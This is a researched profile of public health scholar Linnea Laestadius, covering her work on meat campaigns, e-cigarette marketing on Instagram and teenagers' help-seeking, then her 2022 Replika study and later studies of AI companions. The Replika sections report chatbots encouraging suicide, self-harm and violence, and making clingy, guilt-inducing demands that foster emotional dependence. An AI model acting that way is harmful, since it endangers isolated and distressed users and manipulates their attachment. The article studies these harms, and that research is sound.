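# Linnea Laestadius, public health researcher of AI companions

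## Training, posts and first research on food policy

Linnea Laestadius is a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who studies how commercial products and online communication affect people's health. She is first author of *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2022), an early and widely cited study of mental health harms among users of the companion chatbot Replika. The Washington Post quoted her in a March 2023 story about people who had fallen in love with their chatbots and then, in effect, lost them to a software update. Some policies now require chatbots to remind users, regularly or constantly, that they are not talking to a human. In February 2026, according to the university's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, she and the sociologist Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may be useless or even harmful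 to people who are already isolated.

A companion chatbot is a program that holds personal conversations and acts as a friend, partner or confidant. People use it for the conversation itself, whereas they use an ordinary assistant program for tasks such as writing a letter or finding a recipe. The company Luka launched Replika, one of the first widely used companion chatbots, in 2017. Each user names and shapes one artificial companion and returns to the same character every time. Laestadius's 2022 paper uses the term "social chatbot" for these programs.

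Laestadius did her doctoral research on meat before she turned to AI companions. Her degrees are in economics and policy, with none in computing or psychology.

### Education and posts

According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), Laestadius earned a BA in economics from American University in Washington in 2006, then worked in legislative research at the MayaTech Corporation in Silver Spring, Maryland, until 2010. Her main project there was the State Cancer Legislative Database of the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency. While at MayaTech, she earned a Master of Public Policy with a concentration in health policy from George Washington University in 2009. She then did a short internship at the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, in 2010.

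She received her PhD in health policy and management in 2013 from the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health in Baltimore. While working on it she was a research assistant and fellow at the Center for a Livable Future, a Johns Hopkins center concerned with food systems and public health, and her earliest papers are in the same field. One, from 2012, looked at how newspapers covered a large 2010 recall of eggs from Iowa. In others she and her colleagues compared the pesticide residues that regulations allow on produce, and investigated what state and local health departments do about industrial livestock farms. These papers and her dissertation deal with policy questions, mostly about who has the authority to act on a health problem and whether they use it.

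In 2013 she moved to Milwaukee as an assistant professor at the Joseph J. Zilber School of Public Health, now the Joseph J. Zilber College of Public Health, and she became associate professor in 2019. Michigan State University (2026) still called her associate professor in a February news release, as did Kokal (2026), who interviewed her for Milwaukee's public radio station. By August 2026 her University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee profile page, *Linnea Laestadius, PhD, MPP*, listed her as full professor and director of the Master of Public Health program. She was most likely promoted during 2026.

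### Why campaign groups kept quiet about meat

In her dissertation, Laestadius examined why organizations with good reason to want people to eat less meat so seldom told them to. She had little doubt about the underlying science. On WUWM radio, in *Who's Getting the Word Out* (2015), she cited an estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that livestock account for 14.5% of human-caused greenhouse gas emissions. People who eat no meat have the lowest emissions, she said, but any reduction from current levels would help. If that is right, environmental groups that urge their members to drive less and insulate their houses have an obvious reason to ask them to eat less meat too, but most hardly did so.

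Laestadius compared environmental, food-focused and animal protection groups in the United States, Canada and Sweden, and published the results in three papers with Roni Neff, Colleen Barry and Shannon Frattaroli. The first (*Climatic Change*, 2013) is about what the groups did. The second (*Global Environmental Change*, 2014) is about why they did or did not campaign. The third (*Environmental Communication*, 2016) is about why the groups that spoke up requested so little.

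The researchers interviewed the groups' staff and, for the first paper, also drew on the groups' websites and outreach materials. Accounts of the sample size differ. The Johns Hopkins Center for Livable Future's *Despite Evidence, NGOs Lack Incentive to Address Role of Meat Consumption* (2014) gives 34 groups for the second paper. My Search for Green (2017), a student blog that summarizes the first paper in unusual detail, also gives 34, of which 18 were environmental. The animal advocacy organization Faunalytics gives 35 for the first paper, in *Non-governmental Organizations, Meat Consumption And Climate Change*, and 48 for the second, in *We Don't Tell People What To Do*. The center's figure is probably the most reliable, since the center helped fund the work and Neff ran one of its programs.

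Laestadius, Neff and colleagues (2013) reported in *Meat consumption and climate change* that almost all the groups had at least mentioned meat and climate change on their websites, but few had set up a formal campaign. According to My Search for Green, six of the 18 environmental groups had nothing on their sites that encouraged readers to change their meat consumption for the climate's sake. The other 12 included it in a longer list of things a person could do.

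Animal protection and food-focused groups did most of the active outreach, particularly in the US and Canada, and animal protection groups asked for bigger cuts in meat consumption than environmental groups did. Few groups of any kind sought national policies to reduce consumption, although some American groups worked on the Farm Bill, the main federal law on agriculture and food. TABLE, a research network on food, highlighted the finding that consumers were getting mixed messages about how much meat they should eat and which kinds.

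The sample was not representative, and the researchers left out blogs and social media, which may have led them to underestimate what the groups were doing. Much of Laestadius's later research, by contrast, consists of reading social media posts.

### Their reasons

For the second paper, the researchers used grounded theory, a qualitative method that builds an explanation from the data instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. Researchers using it label interview passages by subject, compare them and revise the labels, repeating these steps until they have an overall explanation. The method suits the study of motives that nobody has yet catalogued, but it cannot show how common each motive is among campaign groups in general.

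The main reason was organizational mission. In *We don't tell people what to do*, Laestadius, Neff and colleagues (2014) found that few staff members considered meat consumption, as a climate issue, part of their group's core mission. Most of those interviewed did think the issue was important and fell within their broader mission, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future. Food and animal welfare groups saw climate change as the environmentalists' job, while the environmentalists were unwilling to take resources away from other climate work such as energy policy. Neff called this a gap in the ownership of the issue.

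Staff also gave more tactical reasons. They saw little public or political appetite for the subject, doubted that campaigns aimed at individual behavior work, and worried about alienating both the public and the farmers they worked with. Many environmental groups were reluctant to campaign for personal behavior change of any kind. One American staff member, quoted by Faunalytics, said groups hesitated because "it's a personal choice issue, and people like to eat meat." Laestadius made a similar point to WUWM, saying that people get defensive about their diets very quickly because what they eat is tied to culture, gender, class and health.

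Reluctance to meddle in private choices cannot be the full explanation, however. Environmental groups told the researchers that they preferred to work through public policy, litigation and pressure on companies. They could have used those methods to address meat without lecturing individuals, but according to the first paper, few did. Explanations based on the groups' missions and their belief that the issue had no political future fit both facts better.

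Animal protection groups had far fewer qualms about addressing personal diet, but criticizing industrial livestock farming on climate grounds invites the reply that small "sustainable" farms are the answer, and these groups did not want to promote another way of raising animals for slaughter. Laestadius and her co-authors suggested that different kinds of groups collaborate, or that someone establish new organizations specifically to work on this issue. Both proposals follow from the diagnosis that meat is no group's core business, a problem that more evidence about emissions would not fix.

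### Less meat or better meat

In the third paper, *No Meat, Less Meat, or Better Meat* (2016), Laestadius, Neff and colleagues turned to the content of the messages. They drew on interviews with 27 staff members to try to explain why so few groups promoted meat-free diets, and why some advised people both to eat less meat and to switch to meat from grass-fed animals.

Strategy consistently led groups to make modest requests, and their missions shaped the specifics of what they asked for. Some staff members were also personally uncomfortable with meat-free diets, which led to smaller requests too. Interviews revealed this discomfort, which an organization is unlikely to mention in a strategy document and which a survey of published campaign material would not have found.

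In the WUWM interview, Laestadius explained a problem with the advice to buy "better" meat. Large industrial producers can be more efficient, so a pound of their beef may cause lower emissions than a pound of grass-fed beef. But she considers grass-fed beef much better for public health on almost every other measure. A group that recommends it for the sake of the climate may therefore be wrong about the climate benefit, even though the advice is good overall.

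The three papers are good evidence of how staff in these organizations understood their own choices in the early 2010s. They are weaker evidence of which reason settled the matter inside any one group, since people who explain a decision afterwards tend to give the respectable version. Interviews with campaigners also cannot show whether the public would have reacted as badly as the campaigners feared, which would require an experiment with the messages themselves. The work also reached an audience beyond its field. Laestadius spoke in London in February 2015 at a workshop on campaign groups' efforts to change meat consumption, and a later scientific review, *Prospects for sustainability of pig production in relation to climate change*, cites her interviews as evidence of how little anyone was doing to reduce demand for meat.

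### From campaigners to companies

If campaigners will not ask people to change their diets, another option is to change the food, which Laestadius began studying almost immediately. In 2015 she published two papers on public perceptions of in-vitro meat, which is grown from animal cells in a laboratory. One of them, written with her student M. Caldwell, used reader comments on online news articles. She explained in a 2016 University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee interview, *At the busy intersection of high-tech and the public's health*, that an engineered substitute is attractive because it replaces meat on the plate without requiring people to learn new habits.

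But she warned against putting technology on a pedestal as a "magic fix", saying it would do nothing about the inequality behind food insecurity and might not make anyone's diet healthier. She questioned whether the companies behind the substitutes were ethical in where they sourced their products and what they paid their workers. She also said regulators had very little precedent for dealing with laboratory-grown meat. In the same interview she described her new research on e-cigarette posts on Instagram as part of the same "intersection of public health and technology".

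According to an undated notice for journalists on Newswise, a press-release service, her interest in technology and tobacco began during her time at Johns Hopkins. But her listed peer-reviewed papers from those years are all about food, and the first on e-cigarettes dates from 2016.

Laestadius's dissertation was about nonprofit groups and their reluctance to act, but after she moved to Milwaukee, much of her work was about businesses. Public health researchers call this field the commercial determinants of health, meaning the ways in which companies' products, marketing and other practices affect people's health. Cigarettes are the standard example. A smoker's illness depends partly on the smoker's choices, but also on what the manufacturer put in the product, how it advertised, and what it did to hold off regulation. The idea extends well beyond tobacco. In *Harmful Marketing*, Westling,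 Gordon and colleagues (2025) list the term alongside alcohol, processed food, fossil fuels, firearms and opioids. A researcher who takes this view of a harmful product examines its design and promotion as well as its users' habits.

Her University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee profile lists her research areas as the commercial determinants of health, non-medical technologies, and online communication that bears on health. It describes her methods as qualitative and mixed, the latter combining interviews or close reading with counting. Much of her current work is about social media content that promotes commercial products relevant to health, especially tobacco and nicotine, and about the implications of AI chatbots for mental health, where the profile mentions both opportunities and harms. Her work on chatbots is recent. Of the 45 peer-reviewed papers in her June 2023 CV, only the Replika study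 was about them.

Laestadius has continued to do some research on food, although the profile describes her work on food technology and alternatives to animal products in the past tense. In 2022 she and three colleagues, including Jillian Fry, a co-author from her time at Johns Hopkins, published a study of how American newspapers cover efforts to reduce high-meat diets and wasted food.

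## Research on social media, vaping and teenagers in distress

Laestadius began studying what people write online while she was still researching meat. In August 2013, news sites covered the world's first hamburger made from laboratory-grown meat, and readers argued about it in the comments. For *Is the future of meat palatable?*, Laestadius and Caldwell (2015) collected 814 of these comments, written by 462 people on seven American news sites, including those of The New York Times, CNN and National Public Radio. They used qualitative content analysis, a method of sorting a defined set of texts or images into categories by written rules and counting the results, with more emphasis on the themes than on the counts.

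Some commenters welcomed the new meat for its environmental and public health benefits, but others found the environmental case unconvincing or objectionable. The overall tone was more negative than positive, and the main complaints were that the product was unnatural, risky and unappetizing. Laestadius and Caldwell advised supporters to work out a regulatory strategy that would build trust, and to talk more about what the meat could do for the person eating it than about solving global problems.

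Laestadius was the sole author of a second paper, on the ethical arguments in the same comments. According to Faunalytics' *Clean Meat*, some opponents thought lab-grown meat was better for animals than farming but worse than giving up meat. Others feared that only corporations and governments could afford to make it, which would further concentrate control of the food supply. She concluded that promoters should present it as one option among several and involve the public in its development.

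*Is the future of meat palatable?*, the 2014 conference version of the comments study, justifies the method as a way to capture opinion "without researcher intervention". Nobody had asked these readers whether the burger was unnatural, so they raised that objection themselves. But people who comment on news articles are not a cross-section of the public, so their comments cannot show how many Americans share an objection. Researchers also cannot ask the commenters what they meant. Most of Laestadius's later research on social media posts has the same limits.

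### Vaping on Instagram

In September 2014, according to her CV, Laestadius presented a case study of a KFC marketing campaign built on content made by customers. A month later, she and her colleagues were collecting Instagram posts about e-cigarettes, in which it was also hard to tell businesses from customers.

On October 17, 2014, Laestadius, Meyer and Cho collected the 60 most recent posts with the hashtag #ecig and the 60 most recent with #vape for their paper *#VapeLife* (2015). They dropped any that had disappeared or become private by January, which left 85. Small e-cigarette brands, vendors and their representatives had made 50 of these. Across businesses and ordinary users, 69 posts carried hashtags that expressed an identity or a community, such as #vapelife and #cloudchaser.

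In the journal version, *Vapelife* (2016), Laestadius, Wahl and Cho reported that none of the 85 posts criticized e-cigarettes or featured a major brand, and few mentioned health benefits. More than half showed or mentioned "mods", larger devices that users can customize. The number of #vape posts on Instagram grew by about 4.2 million between March 2014 and October 2015, while #ecig posts grew by about 740,000.

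The sample is tiny and comes from one day, so the percentages mean little. The absence of health talk in the posts is more interesting. Public health researchers mostly argued about whether e-cigarettes were a safer substitute for cigarettes, but the people posting treated them as gadgets and vaping as a hobby with its own community. Most of this promotion came from outside the big tobacco companies, so monitoring only those companies would have missed it.

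Laestadius then won a federal grant for a larger study of the subject, *Refilling addiction: Investigating Marketing for E-liquid on Instagram*, funded by the National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco center. E-liquid is the fluid, usually flavored and often containing nicotine, that an e-cigarette heats into vapor. She dates the project from 2017 to 2020, but Grantome, a database of federal research grants, lists an end date of April 2019, so she probably received an extension. In June 2018, she also testified about e-cigarettes before a committee of Milwaukee's Common Council.

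The first large study from the grant, *From Apple to Werewolf* (Laestadius, Wahl and colleagues, 2019), analyzed the content of 1,000 randomly sampled posts and found that 61.1% promoted e-liquid. Vape shops and brand "ambassadors" were the most frequent promoters. Almost 80% of the promotional posts featured a flavored liquid, most often a sweet one, and only about a third made any claim about the product's benefits or quality. Most of the marketing relied on good flavor, an edgy image and elaborate label art.

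A rule against false health claims does little about an advertisement that makes no health claim. The researchers were especially worried about the posts' appeal to young people, but a count of posts cannot show who saw them. *#Vape*, a 2020 study that used machine learning to classify Instagram images, partly addressed this with account data from vaping influencers, which showed that considerable proportions of their followers were between 13 and 17.

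### Reactions to the posts and the warnings

*Assessing the Appeal of Instagram Electronic Cigarette Refill Liquid Promotions and Warnings* (Laestadius, Penndorf and colleagues, 2019) used 12 focus groups to examine how people responded to this marketing. The groups met in the Milwaukee area between September and December 2018. The 69 participants were 18 to 24 years old and looked at Instagram at least weekly. There were three groups each for vapers, smokers, people who did both, and people who used no tobacco. Each group saw five real posts and the profile pages of the accounts that posted them. Participants circled what they liked and disliked, rated each product on five-point scales, and discussed the posts with an independent moderator.

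| Group | Participants | Seems healthy | Would try if a close friend offered | Would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 19 | 1.95 | 2.80 | 1.52 |
| Smokers | 12 | 2.51 | 3.54 | 2.24 |
| Vapers | 20 | 3.04 | 4.01 | 2.26 |
| Dual users | 18 | 2.47 | 3.97 | 2.57 |

Non-users gave the lowest ratings. They had almost no interest in buying the liquid, but their willingness to try it was close to the middle of the scale. Nicotine-free liquids with attractive designs and familiar food flavors appealed to them most.

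Many participants trusted individual users with sponsorship deals more than shops or brands, because these users' posts looked like something a friend might share. Some also took a sponsorship as a sign that somebody had vetted the product. That trust faded once a user seemed to be posting only for money. Imagery from vaping culture put off people in every group, including vapers, who did not want to be associated with it.

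Since August 2018 the FDA had required a warning covering 20% of the image, stating that the product contains nicotine and that nicotine is addictive. Participants disliked it mainly because it spoiled the picture. One vaper compared it to the explicit-lyrics label on an album cover. It made little impression on people who already used nicotine and knew they were addicted, but non-users took it more seriously, and one likened it to a "road closed" sign. Years later Laestadius raised a similar problem with reminders that a chatbot is not human, since many users already know this.

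Laestadius and colleagues pointed out that if sellers promote more nicotine-free liquid to avoid the warning, they will be promoting the product that most attracts people who do not vape. They also thought that restricting cartoons and colorful labels might be more practical than restricting flavors, since flavors may help some smokers switch.

These reactions came from a discussion and do not measure the warning's effect. The posts were real and differed in many ways, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the warning from that of everything else in the image. They cite an experiment by Guillory and others that used tweets from an invented e-cigarette company. Warnings made the product seem less healthy to e-cigarette users but did not make them less willing to try it. This fits what the nicotine users in Milwaukee said.

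In 2020 Laestadius, Wahl, Cho and J. Vassey published a study of whether e-liquid promotions on Instagram complied with the FDA's warning rule. Other research suggests that compliance is poor even among companies that regulators can easily identify. Truth Initiative's *Nearly 90% of Instagram posts by tobacco companies violate either federal regulations* summarizes a study in which the vast majority of posts from tobacco brands' own accounts broke the warning rules. Shops and sponsored users are probably harder to police. Even focus group participants who knew about the FDA rule were unsure whether it covered sponsored users.

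### The partnership with Campos-Castillo

Laestadius's research on teenagers in distress came out of her partnership with Celeste Campos-Castillo, then in the sociology department at Milwaukee. Campos-Castillo had moved to Michigan State University by December 2022, when the Replika paper listed her there. In February 2026, *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) introduced her as an associate professor of media and information at Michigan State.

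The earliest joint work in that CV is about vaping. In August 2019 they and a student presented a paper on how vape shops responded when the FDA put them in a regulatory category. By then they had also begun research on adolescents, with a 2019 grant from a University of Wisconsin–Madison program on technology and adolescent mental wellness to study how Latinx teenagers manage privacy on social networks.

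Campos-Castillo led that grant and every later youth mental health grant on which Laestadius lists her as a partner. Their work together draws on sociological questions about trust, privacy and how people choose whom to ask for help. Laestadius brought experience in qualitative analysis, knowledge of how platforms work, and an interest in what companies and regulators should do. She had written the Instagram chapter for a handbook of social media research methods in 2017.

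Two of their 2021 papers draw on the same interviews. In June and July 2019 the team interviewed 43 Latinx adolescents, 25 girls and 18 boys aged 13 to 17, at a Milwaukee community organization with a summer youth program. All posted on social media at least once a week. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and every participant chose English although a Spanish-speaking interviewer was available.

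### Automatic alerts about self-injury

Facebook was already using machine learning to look for signs of suicidal thinking in American users' posts. If its staff judged the risk to be high, they notified local emergency services. Users, including minors, could not opt out. For *Perceptions of Alerts Issued by Social Media Platforms* (2021), Laestadius, Craig and Campos-Castillo asked the teenagers how they would feel about a similar system that told an adult when they or their friends posted about self-harm. The question came up in 42 interviews; one other ran out of time.

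Most of the teenagers liked the idea. They said that people often post about their struggles and nobody does anything, and that parents frequently have no idea how their children feel. They thought an alert would bring help sooner. Adults had responded less favorably in earlier research.

They worried most about accuracy. Ariona, a 14-year-old quoted under a pseudonym, said that after a hard test she and her friends joke about wanting to kill themselves. An algorithm that treated such a joke as serious could cause a family argument or send an ambulance to the house. Laestadius and colleagues concluded that developers would have to account for adolescents' sarcasm and exaggeration, and for cultural differences in how people express depression.

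The teenagers disagreed about who should receive the alert. Most suggested parents, but only if the parents would respond well. One girl described a friend whose parents got angry when she mentioned depression. Emergency services seemed safer but excessive for less serious cases, and some participants feared that an alert to the school would lead to gossip or a lasting label. The researchers therefore proposed that platforms ask adolescents in advance whether they want alerts and who should get them. They knew of no platform that offered this choice at the time.

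None of the 42 objected to a company analyzing and storing information about their mental health. This should not be read as informed consent, because the interviewers did not ask about commercial privacy directly, and the researchers suggested that the teenagers may not have known the risks. The team also did not specifically recruit people who had injured themselves, so most of the support may come from people who would never trigger an alert. People whose posts would trigger one might stop posting, and possibly stop looking for help online, if they knew that a post could bring their parents or the police. The researchers called for more work on that possibility, which seems to me the most serious objection to the scheme.

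### Choosing an adult to tell

In the other paper, *Seeking Help From Trusted Adults in Response to Peers’ Social Media Posts* (2021), Campos-Castillo, Thomas and colleagues looked at the same problem without the algorithm. They wanted to know what a teenager does after seeing a worrying post by a friend. A preliminary focus group of 15 young people helped them identify common concerns, such as feeling like a failure or having suicidal thoughts. Each interviewee then sorted cards naming these concerns, picking out the ones they would report to an adult if a friend posted about them. Interviewers asked which adult they would tell and why.

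Of the 43 participants, 34 named one of their own parents, 24 the friend's parent, 19 a teacher and 15 a school counselor. Girls were more likely than boys to name their own parents (88% versus 67%) and teachers (52% versus 33%), but these differences are rough estimates because only 18 participants were boys.

The researchers used grounded theory, as in Laestadius's study of campaign groups, to explain the choices. Teenagers looked first for someone physically or emotionally close to them or to the friend. They also wanted an adult with authority, such as a teacher who can stop bullying, or with relevant life experience, such as an older sister who may have been through something similar.

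Both qualities had drawbacks. Adults with authority can punish as well as protect, and some boys in particular avoided school staff for that reason. Some children of immigrants felt that their parents had grown up too differently to understand them. Campos-Castillo and colleagues linked the boys' wariness to research on the harsh discipline and close surveillance that Latino boys face in American schools. That link is plausible, but the interviews did not test it. The interviews were also about hypothetical posts, so they show whom teenagers think they should tell, which might differ from whom they would tell in a real emergency.

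Participants wanted an adult who could comfort the friend, give useful advice or get something done. To the researchers' surprise, none of them seemed to care whether the adult understood social media.

### From teenagers' posts to Replika

The dates of their grants and papers suggest how the two researchers came to study chatbots, although this is an inference and not their own explanation. After the 2019 privacy grant, the Madison program funded them again in 2020 and 2021 to study adolescents who alert parents to distressed posts by their peers. The chatbot research overlapped with this work, since the team collected the Reddit posts for its Replika study on April 14, 2021, four months before the paper on alerts appeared.

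The other link is *Chatbots as Social Support Actors*, a project that Campos-Castillo led from 2021 to 2023, with Laestadius as co-investigator. Meta funded it through a call for proposals on safety and community health at Instagram, the platform whose vaping promotions Laestadius had spent years documenting. She gives only years for the grant, so it is unclear whether the project began before or after the team collected the Reddit posts.

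The subject matter also helps explain the move to AI companions. The Milwaukee teenagers wanted someone who would listen and help, but they feared that adults would punish them, dismiss them or let the news get around school. In 2026 Campos-Castillo told Higley that many people believe a chatbot won't judge them, tease them or turn others at school or work against them, and that this belief encourages them to confide in it. Replika offered such a listener, and its users were already discussing it on Reddit. Laestadius could study their posts much as she had studied the comments about the hamburger.

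## The 2022 study of Replika users

Most research on Replika before Laestadius's study was favorable. In interviews and surveys, users said the app eased their loneliness, helped them cope and did not judge them. But two of the main studies used data collected in spring 2019, before Luka made the app more immersive and began charging for some previously free features. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) asked how using Replika affected people's mental health and whether it carried risks.

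Three of the five authors were students. Andrea Bishop was an undergraduate in political science, Michael Gonzalez was a doctoral student in environmental health sciences, and Diana Illenčík was about to start a doctorate in sociology. Laestadius was an associate professor of public health policy. The paper's biographical notes list Campos-Castillo, who later moved to Michigan State, as an associate professor of sociology at Milwaukee. The funding statement lists only student research support, from the university's program for undergraduate research fellows. The paper appeared online in *New Media & Society* in December 2022 but not in an issue until October 2024, so some later work cites it as a 2024 paper.

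### Collecting and coding the posts

The team searched an archive of Reddit for posts in r/Replika, a public forum for the app's users that had 36,800 members in late 2021. The keywords covered mental health in general, loneliness, suicide and self-injury, and specific conditions such as depression, anxiety, autism and post-traumatic stress disorder. The search returned 742 posts. The researchers removed three duplicates, three posts that users had deleted, and 154 posts unrelated to mental health. They analyzed the remaining 582, which came from 500 usernames and dated from June 2017 to April 2021.

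They used grounded theory, as Laestadius had for the campaign groups. She and Bishop began with "open coding" of 90 posts, labeling what was happening in each incident. They turned these labels into broader ones, which Bishop applied to every post. Before each weekly meeting, Laestadius and Gonzalez independently coded another 20 posts, and the three then discussed them until they agreed. The final codebook had more than 70 codes, most of them named for actions, such as "Missing Replika" and "Replika making threats". All three also installed the app to learn how it worked.

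The last step was to group the codes into categories and find one that tied the others together. The researchers had started with a broad interest in how Replika supports, or fails to support, people who are struggling. So many of the posts described harm that the researchers settled on emotional dependence, a term from psychological research on couples for an excessive and dysfunctional attachment to a partner that continues even though it causes distress. Because this explanation came from the posts, the same posts cannot independently test it.

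Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, with some posts counted in both groups. These figures do not show that Replika harms more users than it helps, because they count posts and some people posted more than once. The sample also included only posts containing a word such as "depressed", "lonely" or "suicide", which contented users have less reason to write. Laestadius and colleagues warn that stories on the forum may differ from those of the average user.

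### How the dependence formed

Users said they had turned to Replika because they were isolated or mentally unwell, and from January 2020 some mentioned the pandemic. Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they found the app, which goes against the common worry that chatbots make sociable people withdraw.

Several people who had been suicidal said that talking to Replika helped them significantly, and one called it a "lifeline". The help came from companionship, and few credited the app's mental health tools. One user role-played a hike and a dinner with Replika and felt valued in an otherwise "miserable" life. Some said that Replika had improved their social skills with other people. It became the only source of support for users with nobody else to rely on, and the researchers thought this was why attachment tended to become excessive.

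The final element was the impression that Replika needed the user in return. The app generated backstories about its family, health and past relationships, and messages about being lonely when the user was away. When users asked whether it was sentient, it gave answers such as "I might be". Most users knew they were talking to software, but they were affected anyway. One wrote both that "she's not real" and that the two of them "really" loved each other. Another told their Replika that they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt.

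### Three sources of harm

The first source of harm was bad responses to people in distress. Some were clumsy, as when Replika changed the subject while a user was explaining their worries. Others were dangerous, and users posted screenshots of replies that encouraged suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or violence. Some people found these funny, but one user, who was close to self-harm and had no "real people" to talk to, wrote that they "needed" Replika's help and that its answers were making things worse. Users also complained that Replika insisted they were anxious or depressed when they felt fine.

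The second was the chatbot's demands. Users called their Replikas "clingy" and "toxic", and some compared them to an abusive partner. Some Replikas sent messages about their own depression or wish to die, and users tried to comfort them. Because people believed the model mirrored whatever they typed, some concluded that they had passed their own illness on to it. One user felt "extreme guilt" for "raising" a depressed Replika but could not delete it, because it was their best friend.

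Luka itself was the third source of distress. Distraught posts increased after every major software update. One user had assumed that "even their Replika" hated them, until they read on the forum that the company had changed the program. New therapy scripts upset users who wanted a friend and felt they had lost one. The worst disruption came in late 2020, when, according to users, Luka moved many free features into its paid Pro subscription. Some who could not afford it wrote about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Others defended the company's need for revenue, but descriptions of serious distress were more common. Users distinguished the underlying AI model, which they knew Luka controlled, from their own named companion, which they saw as another victim of the company.

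Dependence plays a different part in each of these cases. Someone in a crisis who receives a reply encouraging suicide is in danger whether or not they are attached to the chatbot. The researchers argue only that dependence increases the danger, since a casual user could dismiss the reply or leave. The chatbot's demands do harm mainly because of dependence, since an empty threat from a program only hurts someone who cares about the program. The harm from the paywall is the hardest to attribute to dependence. People who lose access to a friend they talk to every day will be upset even if the friendship was good for them, and a post written that week cannot show whether the attachment was dysfunctional or the loss was simply painful.

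### Role-taking and the title

Laestadius and colleagues found that some Replika users worried about the chatbot's welfare. The researchers called this role-taking, in which the user adopts the chatbot's point of view and believes it has needs and feelings that they must attend to. One user who feared becoming "addicted" to Replika also felt guilty for neglecting it, and imagined the chatbot sitting by her phone waiting for them. The fear of addiction would fit an ordinary account of compulsive app use, but the guilt resembles emotional dependence on a person. Existing measures of dependence on social media or the internet cover continued use despite harm, but not worry about the product's welfare.

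This affects what kind of help is likely to work. Cutting down on social media means breaking a habit, but cutting down on Replika feels cruel to a user who believes that it suffers when left alone. The program may also generate pleas for them to stay. The researchers therefore suggested adapting treatments for unhealthy human relationships instead of those for internet overuse. They also criticized Luka for what looked like deliberate ambiguity about whether Replika was sentient. One Instagram advertisement they saw showed a Replika texting its user a selfie and promising to dream about them. They noted that developers stand to profit from heavier use.

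The title sums up the complaint that Replika was too human in its demands and emotions, but not human enough because it responded inappropriately and a company could alter it at will. Better language models might stop the dangerous replies, and developers don't have to make chatbots needy. But Replika's signs of need also helped make users feel appreciated. The paper cites research on Mitsuku, an older and more predictable chatbot that people failed to befriend, as a sign that less humanlike programs may bring less harm and less comfort. The researchers could not determine from their data whether a developer could keep the comfort without the harm.

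### What the posts cannot show

The study's most serious weakness is that nearly every post shows a user at only one point in time. Emotional dependence by definition continues over time, and the study's explanation describes a sequence from need to support to attachment to harm, but the researchers rarely saw the same person at two points in that sequence. They acknowledged that they could not model the process with their data, so the order of events comes from users' own accounts and the team's interpretation.

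The posters were self-selected, and people who quietly stopped using the app are mostly missing. The posts are anonymous, so the researchers could not check diagnoses or compare age groups. Their keywords may also have missed newer slang for suicide that people use to avoid moderation. The study is good evidence that these harms occurred and that role-taking was part of some of them, but it does not show how common they were.

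The study also describes an old product. Replika then combined scripted dialogue with Luka's own version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Current models hold a conversation far better, so they probably give fewer absurd replies but also express need more convincingly. But the dangerous replies did not end with that generation. Later researchers cite documented cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm and suicide on Character.AI, a service where users design and talk to many different characters.

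### Larger studies in 2025 and 2026

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed the snapshot problem in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* by following Reddit users for two years each. Their study is a quasi-experiment, which compares people who chose to take something up with similar people who did not. They identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on r/Replika between January 2023 and February 2025, and collected everything they posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. Software trained on posts from mental health forums then estimated how much of their writing expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

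The researchers matched 1,984 of these users with people who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. Replika users fared worse on loneliness and suicidal thoughts than all three comparison groups.

| Comparison group | Matched users | Change in their loneliness language | Replika users' excess: loneliness | Replika users' excess: suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
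| Forums on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | 5,849 | −0.43 | 91% | 52% |
| Forums on voice assistants | 5,657 | −0.47 | 106% | 28% |
| General Reddit users | 6,770 | −0.30 | 63% | 38% |

Loneliness language hardly rose among Replika users (by 0.03 on the scale used in the table). The gap opened mainly because it fell among similar people in the other groups, so the percentages don't show that Replika made people twice as lonely. A second method, which compares each group's change over time, also showed significant increases relative to all three groups, but the increases for loneliness were only 0.44% to 0.58%. Other results were more favorable. Replika users wrote more about other people, and by the matching method they expressed less anxiety than users of voice assistants.

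The design also ends the "before" year at a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may come long after they installed the app. People may join such a forum because they are going through a bad time or because something has gone wrong with their companion, and the study period includes the aftermath of Replika's disputed 2023 update. Posts in the forum, where loneliness is a standard topic, appear to count toward the "after" year. Yuan and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out other causes, such as events in users' offline lives.

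They also interviewed 18 US adults who used Replika, Character.AI or similar apps, and the results were closer to the 2022 findings. Participants valued having a nonjudgmental listener who was always available, and one used the app to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend. Some dreaded losing their companion. One had stopped seeing the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me". When another had nobody around, the chatbot advised looking for more people to talk to, a milder version of the failed responses on r/Replika.

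Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, recruited participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, instead of using forums. Their sample was 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages. Nature Human Behaviour published the journal version in 2026.

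Only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the one they used most. Those who named companionship as their main reason scored lower on a six-item measure of well-being, with a coefficient of −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25) after adjustment for age, gender, relationship status, and how long and how intensively they had used chatbots. Two other measures of companionship, one based on the relationship descriptions and one on the chats, were also associated with lower well-being. The association was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a great deal, but only when the researchers measured companionship by users' stated main purpose. In the survey data, more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being,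 so time spent does not reliably indicate harm.

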